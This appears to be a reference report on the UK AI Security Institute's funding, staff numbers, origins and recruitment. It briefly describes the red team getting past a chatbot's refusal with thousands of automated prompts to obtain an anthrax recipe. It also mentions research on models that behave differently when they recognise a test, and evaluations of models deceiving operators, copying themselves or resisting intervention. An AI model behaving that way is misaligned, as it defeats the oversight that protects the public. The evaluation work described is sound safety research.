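# The UK AI Security Institute's budget and staff as the benchmark for government AI evaluators

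## What a government AI evaluator does and how its size is measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, research ways to reduce the risks, and tell ministers what they find. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Since a reorganisation in 2026, the government's website has listed it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

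A public body that does this kind of testing is a government AI evaluator, whatever its official name. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore each have one, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), republished from the New York Times. AISI is among the largest and best funded, and other governments have begun to treat it as a blueprint. Comparing another institute with it requires comparable figures for money and staff, which governments tend to publish in forms that are easy to misread.

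### AISI's functions

Rishi Sunak's government set out AISI's mission in a founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI by evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

The research programme covered better evaluation methods, practical tools for governing AI, and safety ideas that companies had neglected. The information role was meant to address two problems: developers had no clear channel for telling the government about their systems, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell one another. DSIT thought a trusted public body could act as an intermediary, with everyone taking part voluntarily.

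Developers already tested their own models in 2023, but DSIT argued that the state should test them too, because company tests followed no common standard and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

AISI tests AI models but does not regulate them. DSIT wrote that the institute would not determine regulation, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. When a peer asked in October 2025 about giving it binding functions, the minister described its work as scientific research, in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Its influence depends on what its testers find and on whether companies and ministers act on their findings. When testers break through a model's safeguards, they report the weakness to the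 developer, which tries to fix it. By March 2026 they had found a large number of such vulnerabilities, according to a written answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list changes with every major release. DSIT conceded in 2023 that people disputed the term. AISI's original remit also covered systems built for a single task where the potential for harm was high.

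AI models improve so quickly that test results soon go out of date. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on its home page that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. An ability that evaluators find in one company's newest model may therefore be available to everybody within months. An evaluator has to keep testing for as long as developers keep releasing models, so it needs funding every year.

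An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. DSIT was explicit that an evaluation has no pass mark and sets no condition for release. It named four areas for AISI's early tests:

- abilities that would help someone do deliberate harm, such as hacking or making chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including psychological harm, discrimination and damage to democracy
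- the strength of the safeguards and security around a system
- loss of control, meaning the chance that a system deceives its operators, copies itself or resists human intervention.

In one of AISI's hacking evaluations, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much more quickly, The Star reported. Measuring the task in human hours gives ministers a scale they can understand. The simulation can't show how well the same model would do against a real company whose security staff were fighting back.

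Evaluators can also underestimate a model's abilities when testers fail to draw them out, a problem that DSIT called the "evaluation-capability gap". A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. AISI's researchers now study whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it to the public. If evaluators find a problem then, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets the model or hold it back. If they find the same problem after release, the developer's customers already have the model, and people who want to attack those customers may have it too.

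### The five resources

An evaluator needs money, technical staff, computing power, access to models, and testing software. Money gets the most public attention, probably because it is the simplest to announce, but some of the other four are much harder to buy than the rest.

Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build and run evaluations or do safety research. An evaluator also needs policy and operations staff. AI companies want to hire the same researchers and engineers and pay far more, so a government with a large budget may still struggle to fill its technical posts.

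Computing power limits how many tests a team can run and how thorough they are. The New York Times article reprinted in The Star describes how AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when asked directly, but eventually gave a full recipe after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. A team that could run only a few dozen attempts might have concluded that the safeguard worked. AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded computing capacity for AI research.

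Developers decide whether to give evaluators access to an unreleased model, and how much, at least where no law compels them to share it. A company may only let testers send prompts to the finished model, or it may also explain how it built the model. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but AISI's website lists "privileged access to their development approaches" among its resources. Both could be true if companies describe their general methods but withhold the details of particular models.

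Testing software lets a team write an evaluation once and run it the same way on many models. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so a new evaluator in another country can start with it for free, unlike the other four resources.

An evaluator that lacks one resource cannot make full use of the others. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute lacked access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Without that access, even a good team could test those models only after their public release. Conversely, a company might invite an institute to test a model two weeks before launch, but the institute might have too few engineers to prepare the tests in time. Extra money at that point would hardly help, because recruitment takes months.

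### Reading a budget figure

Governments announce funding for evaluators in at least four forms, and the British record contains examples of most of them.

A start-up sum is a single amount of money for setting up an organisation, often without a fixed period. One example is the £100 million that the British government announced in 2023 for AISI's predecessor, the Taskforce. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT also promised, without stating an amount, to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money.

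An annual budget covers one financial year, which runs from April to March in the British government. In its research spending plans to 2029–30, DSIT (2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025–26.

A multi-year settlement sets budgets for several years at once, so its total is not comparable with a single year's budget. The June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' future budgets, gave AISI £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as a single sum. That total is nearly four times the £66 million budget for 2025–26, but DSIT's plans spread it over four years, at £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The annual budget therefore falls by 9% before inflation. A footnote to the plans gives the purpose of the funding as maintaining current operations.

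A cumulative total is all the money a government has committed since a starting date, sometimes including money for future years. It rises every year even if the annual budget does not.

Comparing budget figures reported in different forms can mislead. The Star compared the £360 million of government money behind AISI with the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would receive in 2026. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £360 million is $480 million, so AISI seems to have 48 times as much. But the article gave no period for the British figure, while the American one covers a single year. The £60 million in DSIT's plans for 2026–27 is about $80 million at the same rate, which is still eight times CAISI's funding, rather than 48.

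Suppose that two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, each announce "£50 million for a new AI institute". Northland's money has to last five years, so its institute can spend £10 million a year. Southland's money is for the coming financial year, and its treasury intends to renew it, so its institute can spend £50 million a year, five times as much, even though the two press releases could be identical. If each institute spends half its budget on technical staff, at a full cost of £200,000 a head, Northland can employ 25 of them and Southland 125. But if Southland's treasury then fails to renew the money, its institute closes after twelve months while Northland's carries on, so it matters how secure the yearly funding is as well as how large.

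The latest British announcement has the same ambiguity. On 24 October 2026 the government promised "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say what period the money would cover, although it gave an annual figure of £10 million for another item in the package, a study of AI and jobs. Added to the planned £60 million, the new money would give AISI £180 million if it all came in one year, or £100 million a year if it were spread evenly over three. Four days later Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, listed it as £120 million for the institute, without the word "additional", so a reader could easily have taken it for the whole budget.

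A fair comparison therefore uses one financial year for each body and keeps new money apart from money ministers had already promised. It should also separate planned spending from actual spending. DSIT warned that its published figures were a guide and might not match what it spent, because it could move money between years and programmes.

Budgets also differ in what they cover. AISI has priority access to public computing that cost more than £1.5 billion, but it shares that computing with other researchers, and the sum is not part of its own £66 million budget. An evaluator that rents computing from a commercial supplier would need a larger budget to do the same work. A budget that includes grants to outside researchers can overstate an institute's size, because its own team may be modest.

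### Counting staff

Staff figures cause similar confusion. They may cover only researchers and engineers, or also the policy, operations and strategy teams. They may or may not include contractors and secondees (people on loan from another employer). AISI was designed to use secondees from the start, and DSIT said in 2023 that companies and civil society organisations had already offered to lend people. Leaving secondees out of the count makes an institute look smaller than it is, but an institute that relies on them may shrink quickly when the loans end.

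Published figures for AISI's size depend on which staff are counted. The Star gave it "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so by its own count its total workforce must be larger than the newspaper's figure. Comparing either number with the total headcount of another country's evaluator would understate AISI's size. The best figure for comparing evaluators is the number of technical staff on a stated date, with secondees and contractors shown separately where the government publishes them. Even that figure can be vague, since "over 100" could mean 101 or 180, and AISI described itself in October 2026 as "scaling quickly".

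### AISI's published resources in November 2026

In November 2026, AISI's website listed £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It also listed access to leading models before their release, AISI's Inspect software, and more than £15 million for grants. The £66 million is DSIT's figure for 2025–26. The plan for 2026–27 was £60 million, before the Treasury promised the extra £120 million.

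## From a £100 million plan for British AI to a safety institute, 2023

AISI's funding goes back to 24 April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the Taskforce. Ministers intended the money mainly to help Britain develop and use its own AI. By the autumn the Taskforce was concentrating on testing other developers' AI for dangers, and in November it became AISI. Other governments now use AISI's resources as a benchmark for their own evaluators, but nothing in the original plan suggests that officials based the £100 million on the cost of running an evaluator.

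### The April plan

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the light-touch policy ministers had settled on by 2022. Existing regulators would oversee how people used AI in each sector, preferably through guidance, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. Officials worried more about bias and discrimination than about catastrophe. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, and in March 2023 the government said it would set up a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind such chatbots.

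The UK government announced the funding a month later in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Taskforce would invest in foundation model infrastructure and in procurement for public services, and ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They hoped to create opportunities for British innovators, build "sovereign" capabilities that public services could use, and make the country globally competitive. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption of these models could triple national productivity growth. The £100 million was in addition to about £900 million for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, and the Taskforce would also help decide how to spend that money.

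Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, because businesses and the public would have to trust AI before they adopted it. The plan's announcement did not propose testing American companies' models for dangerous abilities, which later became AISI's central task.

Readers at the time saw the announcement as industrial policy. Akin Gump (2023), a law firm, told clients that the Taskforce would develop models to rival ChatGPT. Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a forum post written the day after the announcement, thought the main motive was faster economic growth. The law firm probably read too much into the announcement, since ministers had promised to build British capability without committing to train a British chatbot. In a December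 hearing, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Donelan denied that the spending on public computing was a step towards a national language model.

Ministers modelled the new body on the Vaccines Taskforce, the unit that had secured COVID-19 vaccines for Britain. They wanted the same mix of officials and industry experts, direct access to the prime minister, and a chair with the authority to decide quickly. The model also suited a single start-up payment, although an AI evaluator needs money every year, unlike a vaccine unit, which can close once it has bought the vaccines.

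### How safety research took over

The first clear change came on 18 June, when the government appointed a new taskforce chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government made safety research a key focus for the months before a global summit that Britain would host in the autumn. Hogarth said AI safety had lacked resources even as AI's abilities accelerated. Ministers still spoke about growth and public services, and the funding remained £100 million.

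On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report and took its new name. Hogarth now said Sunak had asked him to build, almost from nothing, a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.

The older purposes remained. Ministers listed three jobs for the Taskforce in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September: safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. They still described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI.

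Five weeks later the government described the Taskforce differently. On 26 October Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords that the Taskforce and its £100 million would help put Britain at the forefront of AI safety research (Parallel Parliament). In another answer from around that time, the department dated the Taskforce's launch to June and said its purpose was to evaluate risk (Parallel Parliament). Someone who read only these answers would think the money had been for safety from the start.

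Camrose later conceded part of the point in evidence to a parliamentary committee. He accepted that the tone of the government's March 2023 AI White Paper had stressed innovation, perhaps at the expense of safety, but insisted that its content had not. He said much of the government's effort since then had gone into the Taskforce, AISI and the summit.

### The Downing Street meeting

The Star traced AISI's origin to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

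The meeting took place on 24 May, a month after the government announced the £100 million and two months after it announced the Taskforce. In the joint statement that followed, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and the executives referred to the Taskforce and its funding as already in place. The meeting therefore cannot explain why the government funded the Taskforce or why it committed so much.

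Sunak's meeting with the AI companies may well explain part of what the Taskforce became. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to the summit, and each agreed to let the Taskforce test new models before their release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", although his officials had not yet worked out what that meant. The Taskforce's new mission depended on some such agreement, because it could not test models before release without one.

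The joint statement supports only some of this. In it, the two sides reported discussing risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. But they presented the companies' work with the Taskforce mainly as a way to improve public services, and did not mention access to unreleased models. The two later accounts also differ in emphasis. Sunak remembered the executives warning him, whereas TIME's sources remembered him pressing the executives.

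In 2025 Sunak sought official advice on taking a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies, according to *Business appointment application* (2025), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs. The documents from April and May 2023 are better evidence about the money than his recollection, which may still be accurate.

### The Bletchley summit and the founding of AISI

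Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ritchie and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee had proposed a London meeting on the ethical use of AI in 2018, and had hoped to see it by the end of 2019. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was urging other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

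The summit gave the Taskforce a deadline. Hogarth published his progress report eight weeks before it and cited the deadline when he appealed for recruits and partner organisations. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that the Taskforce had evaluated some existing models in time to give demonstrations at Bletchley.

DSIT later credited the summit with establishing AISI, but Sunak had announced the decision on 26 October, six days before the delegates met, according to Donelan's letter to a Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The summit brought AISI support from abroad and from industry. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed partnerships with Singapore and with the new American institute, which Washington had announced the same week. It also included endorsements from executives at seven technology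 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AISI needed these companies' goodwill because it had no legal power to demand their models.

In AISI's founding paper of 2 November, DSIT made the Taskforce permanent and divided up its work. AISI took over the safety research and the evaluations. The other two missions, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, had dominated the April announcement. They stayed in DSIT as policy functions, as Markson (2023) reported on 3 November in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. DSIT did not say in the paper how much of the £100 million would stay with these two missions. By December the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had set up a separate unit to work on AI in public services.

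### Why the government committed so much

The breadth of the original job most likely explains the size of the April sum. Infrastructure and procurement can easily cost £100 million, and the figure was small compared with the £900 million for computing. It is harder to explain why ministers later attached the same figure to a much narrower safety body and promised to fund it until 2030.

Alarm after ChatGPT's release made a safety body possible, but someone in government also had to want one. Donelan called the release a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the founding paper, and the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on Inforrm, a media law blog, that claims of an existential threat seemed to have jolted Sunak into action. But the government's White Paper, published four months after ChatGPT came out, still put innovation first. Other rich countries had seen the same chatbot and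 had no institute of this kind running by November.

The evidence for Sunak's own role is stronger. He raised the risks with the company heads, according to TIME, and announced their promise of access himself. He had the Taskforce's chair report to him, and he let Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, leave to become the Taskforce's director. The emphasis moved towards safety between the March White Paper and Hogarth's appointment in June, and the Downing Street meeting took place in that period.

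Sunak's government also wanted to lead other countries. Ministers had said in April, when they still planned to spend the money on infrastructure, that Britain would be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A summit and a technically expert institute were ways for a medium-sized country to be heard, and they cost little relative to national budgets.

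The spending also helped ministers defend their decision not to legislate. In December, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill that session. She said no, and added that Britain was investing more than any other nation in AI safety. She argued that a law would take about a year and the next generation of models would arrive within six months, whereas AISI could start testing at once.

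It is difficult to tell how much the advisers mattered. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, advised Sunak and Donelan on developing the Taskforce from April, before it had a chair. He later represented Sunak in the preparations for the summit and became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. He was close to the decisions throughout, but the announcements don't record what he recommended.

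Sunak met the company heads too late for them to affect the April sum. Their warnings could have pushed him further towards safety in May, when he was ready to listen.

### Critics of the focus and of company influence

Some critics in 2023 thought that ministers were neglecting the harms AI was already doing. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, four national academies asked for attention to AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods as well as to existential risk. At AISI's launch, the government promised that the institute would do both, exploring every kind of risk from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme" case of humanity losing control of AI. The academies still had some reason to worry, as The Star's 2026 description of AISI's work listed cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human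 behaviour, but not bias.

Other critics objected to the people around the Taskforce. Byline Times (2023), a British news site, pointed to its links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. It cited Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the advisory board who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. The site asked DSIT whether he still had a financial interest in the company and got no reply. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, pointed out that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, from which Clifford was on sabbatical. Such ties justify asking for disclosure, but they are weak evidence that anyone influenced a decision.

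Members of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the same problem in December. Donelan answered that very few people understood frontier models, and that anyone who did would naturally have some conflicts of interest. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, said she had gone through every line of Hogarth's investments with him. Hogarth, who was unpaid, had agreed to sell everything related to the Taskforce's work at its value on the day of his appointment, so he could not profit from what he learned in the job.

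The sale cost Hogarth a large potential gain. He had been an early investor in Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, The Star reported in May 2026. The department did not plan to publish a declaration of interests for AISI's leaders. When the Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey said Parliament would just have to take Munby's word for it, Munby agreed that this was how the process usually worked in government.

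Clark suggested that large companies might welcome safety policy because it could block smaller rivals, and noted that they had many more people to influence officials than the department had to respond to them. Donelan said that the government wanted extra safety measures only at the very frontier and did not want to shut out smaller companies. She added that companies with as few as five employees had attended the summit.

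A negotiation that summer is better evidence of the companies' power than anyone's shareholdings. TIME reported that British negotiators asked the developers for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies considered this out of the question, and the government dropped the request, partly because testers could run their planned tests through a chat interface. Officials also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument.

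### Control of the money and the pledge to 2030

Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In June ministers had promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccines Taskforce, but the Treasury applied the same controls to the Frontier AI Taskforce as to the rest of DSIT's spending. The taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, and DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money. The reporting line also seemed more ordinary by May 2024, when Camrose told the Lords, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that AISI reported directly to the technology secretary and did not mention the prime minister.

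The first promise of long-term money was the founding paper's pledge to fund AISI at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade. Ministers repeated the pledge in the launch press release but left out DSIT's condition that AISI show a continuing need.

In its pledge, DSIT gave no figure for 2024–25 and did not mention inflation, which would reduce the value of a fixed annual sum. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute now lists is more or less than ministers promised. The policy paper also could not bind a later government, and Sunak lost office in July 2024, eight months after the pledge.

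In the same paper DSIT claimed that, with the initial £100 million, Britain was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country. Donelan repeated the claim at least three times at the December hearing. DSIT offered no figures for other countries, and it counted the whole £100 million as safety money although it had announced most of the plan in April as infrastructure and procurement. The claim was probably true of government bodies that test AI, because so few existed. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI, with its £100 million, had about ten times the budget of the American institute. If the British sum covered two years and the American sum covered one, the ratio of annual budgets was nearer five to one.

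### What the £100 million paid for

It is unclear how much of the £100 million went on safety work, or in which years. DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) covers the year in which the Taskforce became AISI, but neither its summary of expenditure nor its table of spending over time has a separate line for either body. Headings such as "Other Science and Research", at £1.9 billion, are too broad to identify a programme of this size from.

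The wording of the pledge hints that the Taskforce had funding for 2024–25. If so, the £100 million probably covered at least two financial years. Split evenly over two years, that would have been £50 million a year, but DSIT may have planned to spend less in the first year while it was still recruiting.

Researchers' salaries cannot have used much of the money in 2023. The Taskforce had 14 researchers that autumn, and even if each had earned £145,000, the top rate in 2026 for AISI staff below its senior leaders, their pay would have come to about £2 million a year. Computing and outside contractors could have cost much more, as could the two missions that stayed in DSIT. A government that takes £100 million as the cost of starting an evaluator may therefore be copying a figure that also covered other work.

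DSIT spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley summit in 2023–24, according to its *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request. That is more than a quarter of what ministers had announced for the Taskforce, though the department did not say whether any of the summit spending came from the Taskforce's money.

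## Hiring AI researchers into government, 2023 to 2026

When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused his PhD to join the department and had three years' experience in the field, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that September. By 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. To recruit them, the government set aside parts of its normal system for hiring and paying civil servants. It has had less success keeping research leaders. Hogarth named four in May 2024, and three had left those jobs by November 2026.

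### From one researcher to more than 100

At first, Hogarth measured the team's growth in years of experience. In September 2023 he said the team had more than 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI. By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce put the figure at 150 and said its research capacity had tripled. This measure makes a small team look better, because one professor with a long career can add as many years as several young engineers. The Taskforce had 14 researchers that autumn.

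By May 2024 AISI had taken on over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put the team at over 100 technical staff. The two figures may not cover quite the same roles, since AISI's recent technical hires include software engineers, a programme manager and a chief information security officer, and it is unclear whether the 2024 figure would have counted them as researchers. Even so, the team probably tripled in about two years.

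AISI has about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement the institute published in June 2026. The advertisement lists research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security staff, and repeats the figure of over 100 technical staff. The roughly 100 employees that The Star had reported a month earlier were therefore probably the technical staff alone. The figure of 200 is rounded and comes from a recruitment notice, but AISI was in a position to know its own headcount. About half of its staff do something other than research or building and running evaluations.

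### Recruiting outside the usual rules

Hogarth called the Taskforce a "start-up inside government". The Treasury controlled its spending in the ordinary way, but the Taskforce had much more freedom in choosing people.

By law, departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, can make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. AISI asked for help in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the researchers AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

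The Commission and AISI then tried a new arrangement called a class approval. A department normally needs the Commission's consent for each senior appointment it makes without open competition. Under a class approval, AISI could make several appointments of a defined type without seeking consent for each one. In return, it had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its hires. The Commission was satisfied with the results, raised DSIT's allowance, and has since given other organisations the same arrangement.

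DSIT appointed 13 people without open competition in July 2024, and its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request attributed many of its recent exceptions to open competition to short-term technical staff for AISI. A year later, 15 AISI recruits appeared in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), a list covering six months. Pay Band 2 is the director level of the senior civil service, but the AISI recruits on the list include research engineers and software engineers, probably because the Commission classifies people by salary as well as by grade.

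Open competition exists to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, and AISI's exemption weakens that protection. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, denied that the exemption had lowered standards, although her own organisation had designed the scheme. Outsiders can check the best-paid appointments because the names are published, but not those of people hired by exception below that level.

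All 15 recruits had 24-month temporary appointments. Short terms suit people who want to try government and then go back to research elsewhere, but they require AISI to keep replacing or reappointing its specialists to stay the same size.

AISI also borrowed people from universities and a non-profit. Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director in 2023 while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded, to develop tests of AI's effects on society. With eight weeks left before the summit, Hogarth could bring in experienced people this way without asking them to resign. AISI later agreed to create secondment routes with its Canadian counterpart, and it still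 recruits people through secondments and consulting contracts.

Foreign researchers can join the AI Security Institute (AISI) more easily than most of the civil service. AISI can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, while policy and operations staff must meet the standard nationality rules. Security vetting still limits who can join, since the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. AISI has also advertised some senior technical posts without visa sponsorship, including team leader roles in the summer of 2026 that paid £125,000 to £135,000 and required security clearance (*Workstream Lead*).

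In May 2024 the institute announced a San Francisco office to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic and work closely with the Americans, and promised to advertise jobs there soon. By November 2026 its careers page listed desks in London and six other British cities and did not mention San Francisco, so the office does not seem to have become a major source of recruits.

### How salary and allowance add up

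The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs. Its advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, open until 30 September 2026, offered a base salary plus a "technical allowance" to researchers who would attack the safeguards of frontier models.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
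| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At level 7, the base salary of £74,605 and the allowance of £70,395 total £145,000, the most that AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders. Recruits can spend the allowance as they like, so it works like salary for them except that it doesn't count towards their pensions. The employer contributes 28.97% of the base alone, or about £21,600 a year at level 7. If the allowance counted too, the contribution would be about £42,000.

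AISI's maximum pay has not changed since at least April 2025. An advertisement from that month, reposted on JobLeads as *Research Engineer*, offered the same £145,000 at level 7, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By September 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. Inflation has reduced what the total will buy.

The Star reported that many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI pays at most £145,000, or about $195,000 at the newspaper's exchange rate. A company offer of $2 million in salary and shares over four years, which would be modest by the newspaper's description, would be worth $500,000 a year, more than two and a half times AISI's maximum.

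AISI's budget would allow higher salaries. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum salary, their pay and pension contributions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of the £66 million budget. Civil service norms probably restrict salaries more than the budget does. In 2025–26 DSIT paid its interim director general for AI at a full-year rate of £135,000 to £140,000 before any bonus, so a level 7 researcher could already earn more than the official responsible for all of DSIT's AI work. The permanent secretary, who ran DSIT, was paid £170,000 to £175,000. Raising the researchers' ceiling to £200,000 would still leave it far below what companies pay, and ministers would have to explain why a researcher was earning more than the head of the department.

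### Where recruits came from and why

The first recruits in 2023 had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several American AI safety research centres. Jade Leung, who joined that October and became chief technology officer the following spring, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, two of the research directors, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*. Others came from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, interim director from autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

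Irving has explained his reasons for joining at the greatest length. He started in April 2024, after working on AI for ten years. He argued in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate when market pressure pushed each to hurry. He also thought he could make more difference in safety work closely connected with policy, because it had even fewer senior researchers than safety work in general. All but one of the many people he consulted before deciding favoured AISI.

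Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety research inside a company can also speed up AI development, and although he thought the benefits often justified this, he had found that argument uncomfortable. At AISI, he was confident that his work did good overall.

Some younger staff made a similar choice earlier in their careers. Xander Davies, an American who leads the red team, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. According to The Star, some recruits called their time in government a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave.

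Irving published his essay on AISI's own website to attract applicants, and newspapers tend to interview staff who are pleased with their decision. Still, accepting such a large pay cut is some evidence that they mean what they say. These accounts leave out the people for whom the salary was too low, and nobody has published how many people turned AISI down.

AISI also advertises access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing power, and freedom from the pressure to ship products, which many other jobs don't offer. When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical safety research to advise on policy. Two years later he thought he had been wrong. In *Reflections on AISI*, a farewell essay, he wrote that independent researchers had far more room than he had realised from inside a company, because company safety teams tended to settle on a narrow range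 of approaches. He added that bureaucratic friction had in many ways fallen as good results persuaded officials to allow AISI more freedom.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts this recruitment among AISI's successes, given higher private-sector pay. It cites the Civil Service Commission's own account, so it is not an independent check. The growth from 30 researchers to more than 100 technical staff is firmer evidence that people were willing to join.

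### Departures and the leadership changes of 2026

DSIT reports staff turnover only for the department as a whole. In 2025–26, 12.8% of its core staff left the department, and about half of them left the civil service. AISI's rate could easily be higher, because many of its specialists have two-year appointments.

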